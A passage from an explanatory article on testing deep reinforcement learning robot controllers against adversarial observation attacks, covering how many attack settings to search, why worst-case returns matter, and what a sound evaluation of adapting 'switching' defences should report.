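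Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence with full knowledge of how it works, and also with attacks transferred from the static model and attacks that use only the defence's outputs. An attack designed for the defence should do more damage than one that ignores it. If it doesn't, the tester has probably trained the attack badly.

### How many attacks are enough?

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) show that a test can easily miss the strongest attack even when the victim is static. They trained PA-AD attacks with 432 combinations of settings against each of six static defences. The strongest 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% for another, so a tester has to search again for each new victim.

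Their full test covered 18 agents, one for each combination of six defences and three robots. Each agent faced 2,328 attackers: 1,296 trained with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with RS. RS produced the lowest score against ten agents, SA-RL against seven and PA-AD against only one. In the tests of PROTECTED, PA-AD looked like the strongest attack on three of the four robots, but Liu and colleagues trained only 30 RS attacks. A larger search with RS might lower PROTECTED's scores too.

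WocaR fell to 185 on Walker2d in this test, compared with the 2,722 that Liu and colleagues measured. Besides using different attacks, Andam and colleagues retrained every defence for 2 million steps and removed an extra training term that earlier versions used to keep actions similar for similar observations. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the earlier figure was wrong.

Averages over many attacks can also mislead. In one of their examples, the agent with the best mean and median return failed badly under the few strongest attacks, while another agent had no such failures. They recommend reporting the lowest return and the average over the worst few per cent of attacks. Testing this thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot for the six defences.

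### What a sound test would report

A test of a switching victim has to make the same search for strong attacks, and also has to deal with the victim's adaptation. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train attacks on each policy separately, on the average of all policies, and on the min-max objective, with many settings for each.
2. Measure the return of every policy under every saved attack.
3. Use this table of returns to find the best deterministic attack and the best randomised mix.
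4. Run the switching victim from its initial weights against both, and against an attacker who chooses a new attack as the weights change.
5. Repeat the final runs with fresh episodes and with several independently trained policy sets.

Step 2 takes little computation compared with the training. Testing 108 attacks on five policies for 50 episodes each takes at most 27 million simulator steps, a twentieth of the 540 million needed to train that many ordinary attacks on one of the smaller robots. The table also gives an upper estimate of the victim's long-run return under the best mix of those attacks, before the tester runs the switching rule.

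The report should state each attack's objective and what the attacker knows, including whether it sees the current weights, the drawn policy or the victim's actions during the episode. In the three-attack example, the same victim could score anywhere from 2 to 10 depending on these choices, so a single "white-box" score is hard to interpret.

The tester can use the same table of returns to compare switching fairly with two static victims, the most robust single policy and the best fixed mixture. The tester should also train attacks specifically against each static victim, since it may have weaknesses that attacks on the whole set don't exploit.

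The results should include returns during adaptation as well as after it. Suppose a victim earns 1,000 per episode for the first 100 episodes and 5,800 for the next 700. Its final score is 5,800 and its average is 5,200, but a reader couldn't tell from either figure that the robot may have fallen a hundred times. Averages over the first 10, 100 and 800 episodes, and the number of falls in each period, would let a reader judge whether the victim adapts fast enough for a given use.
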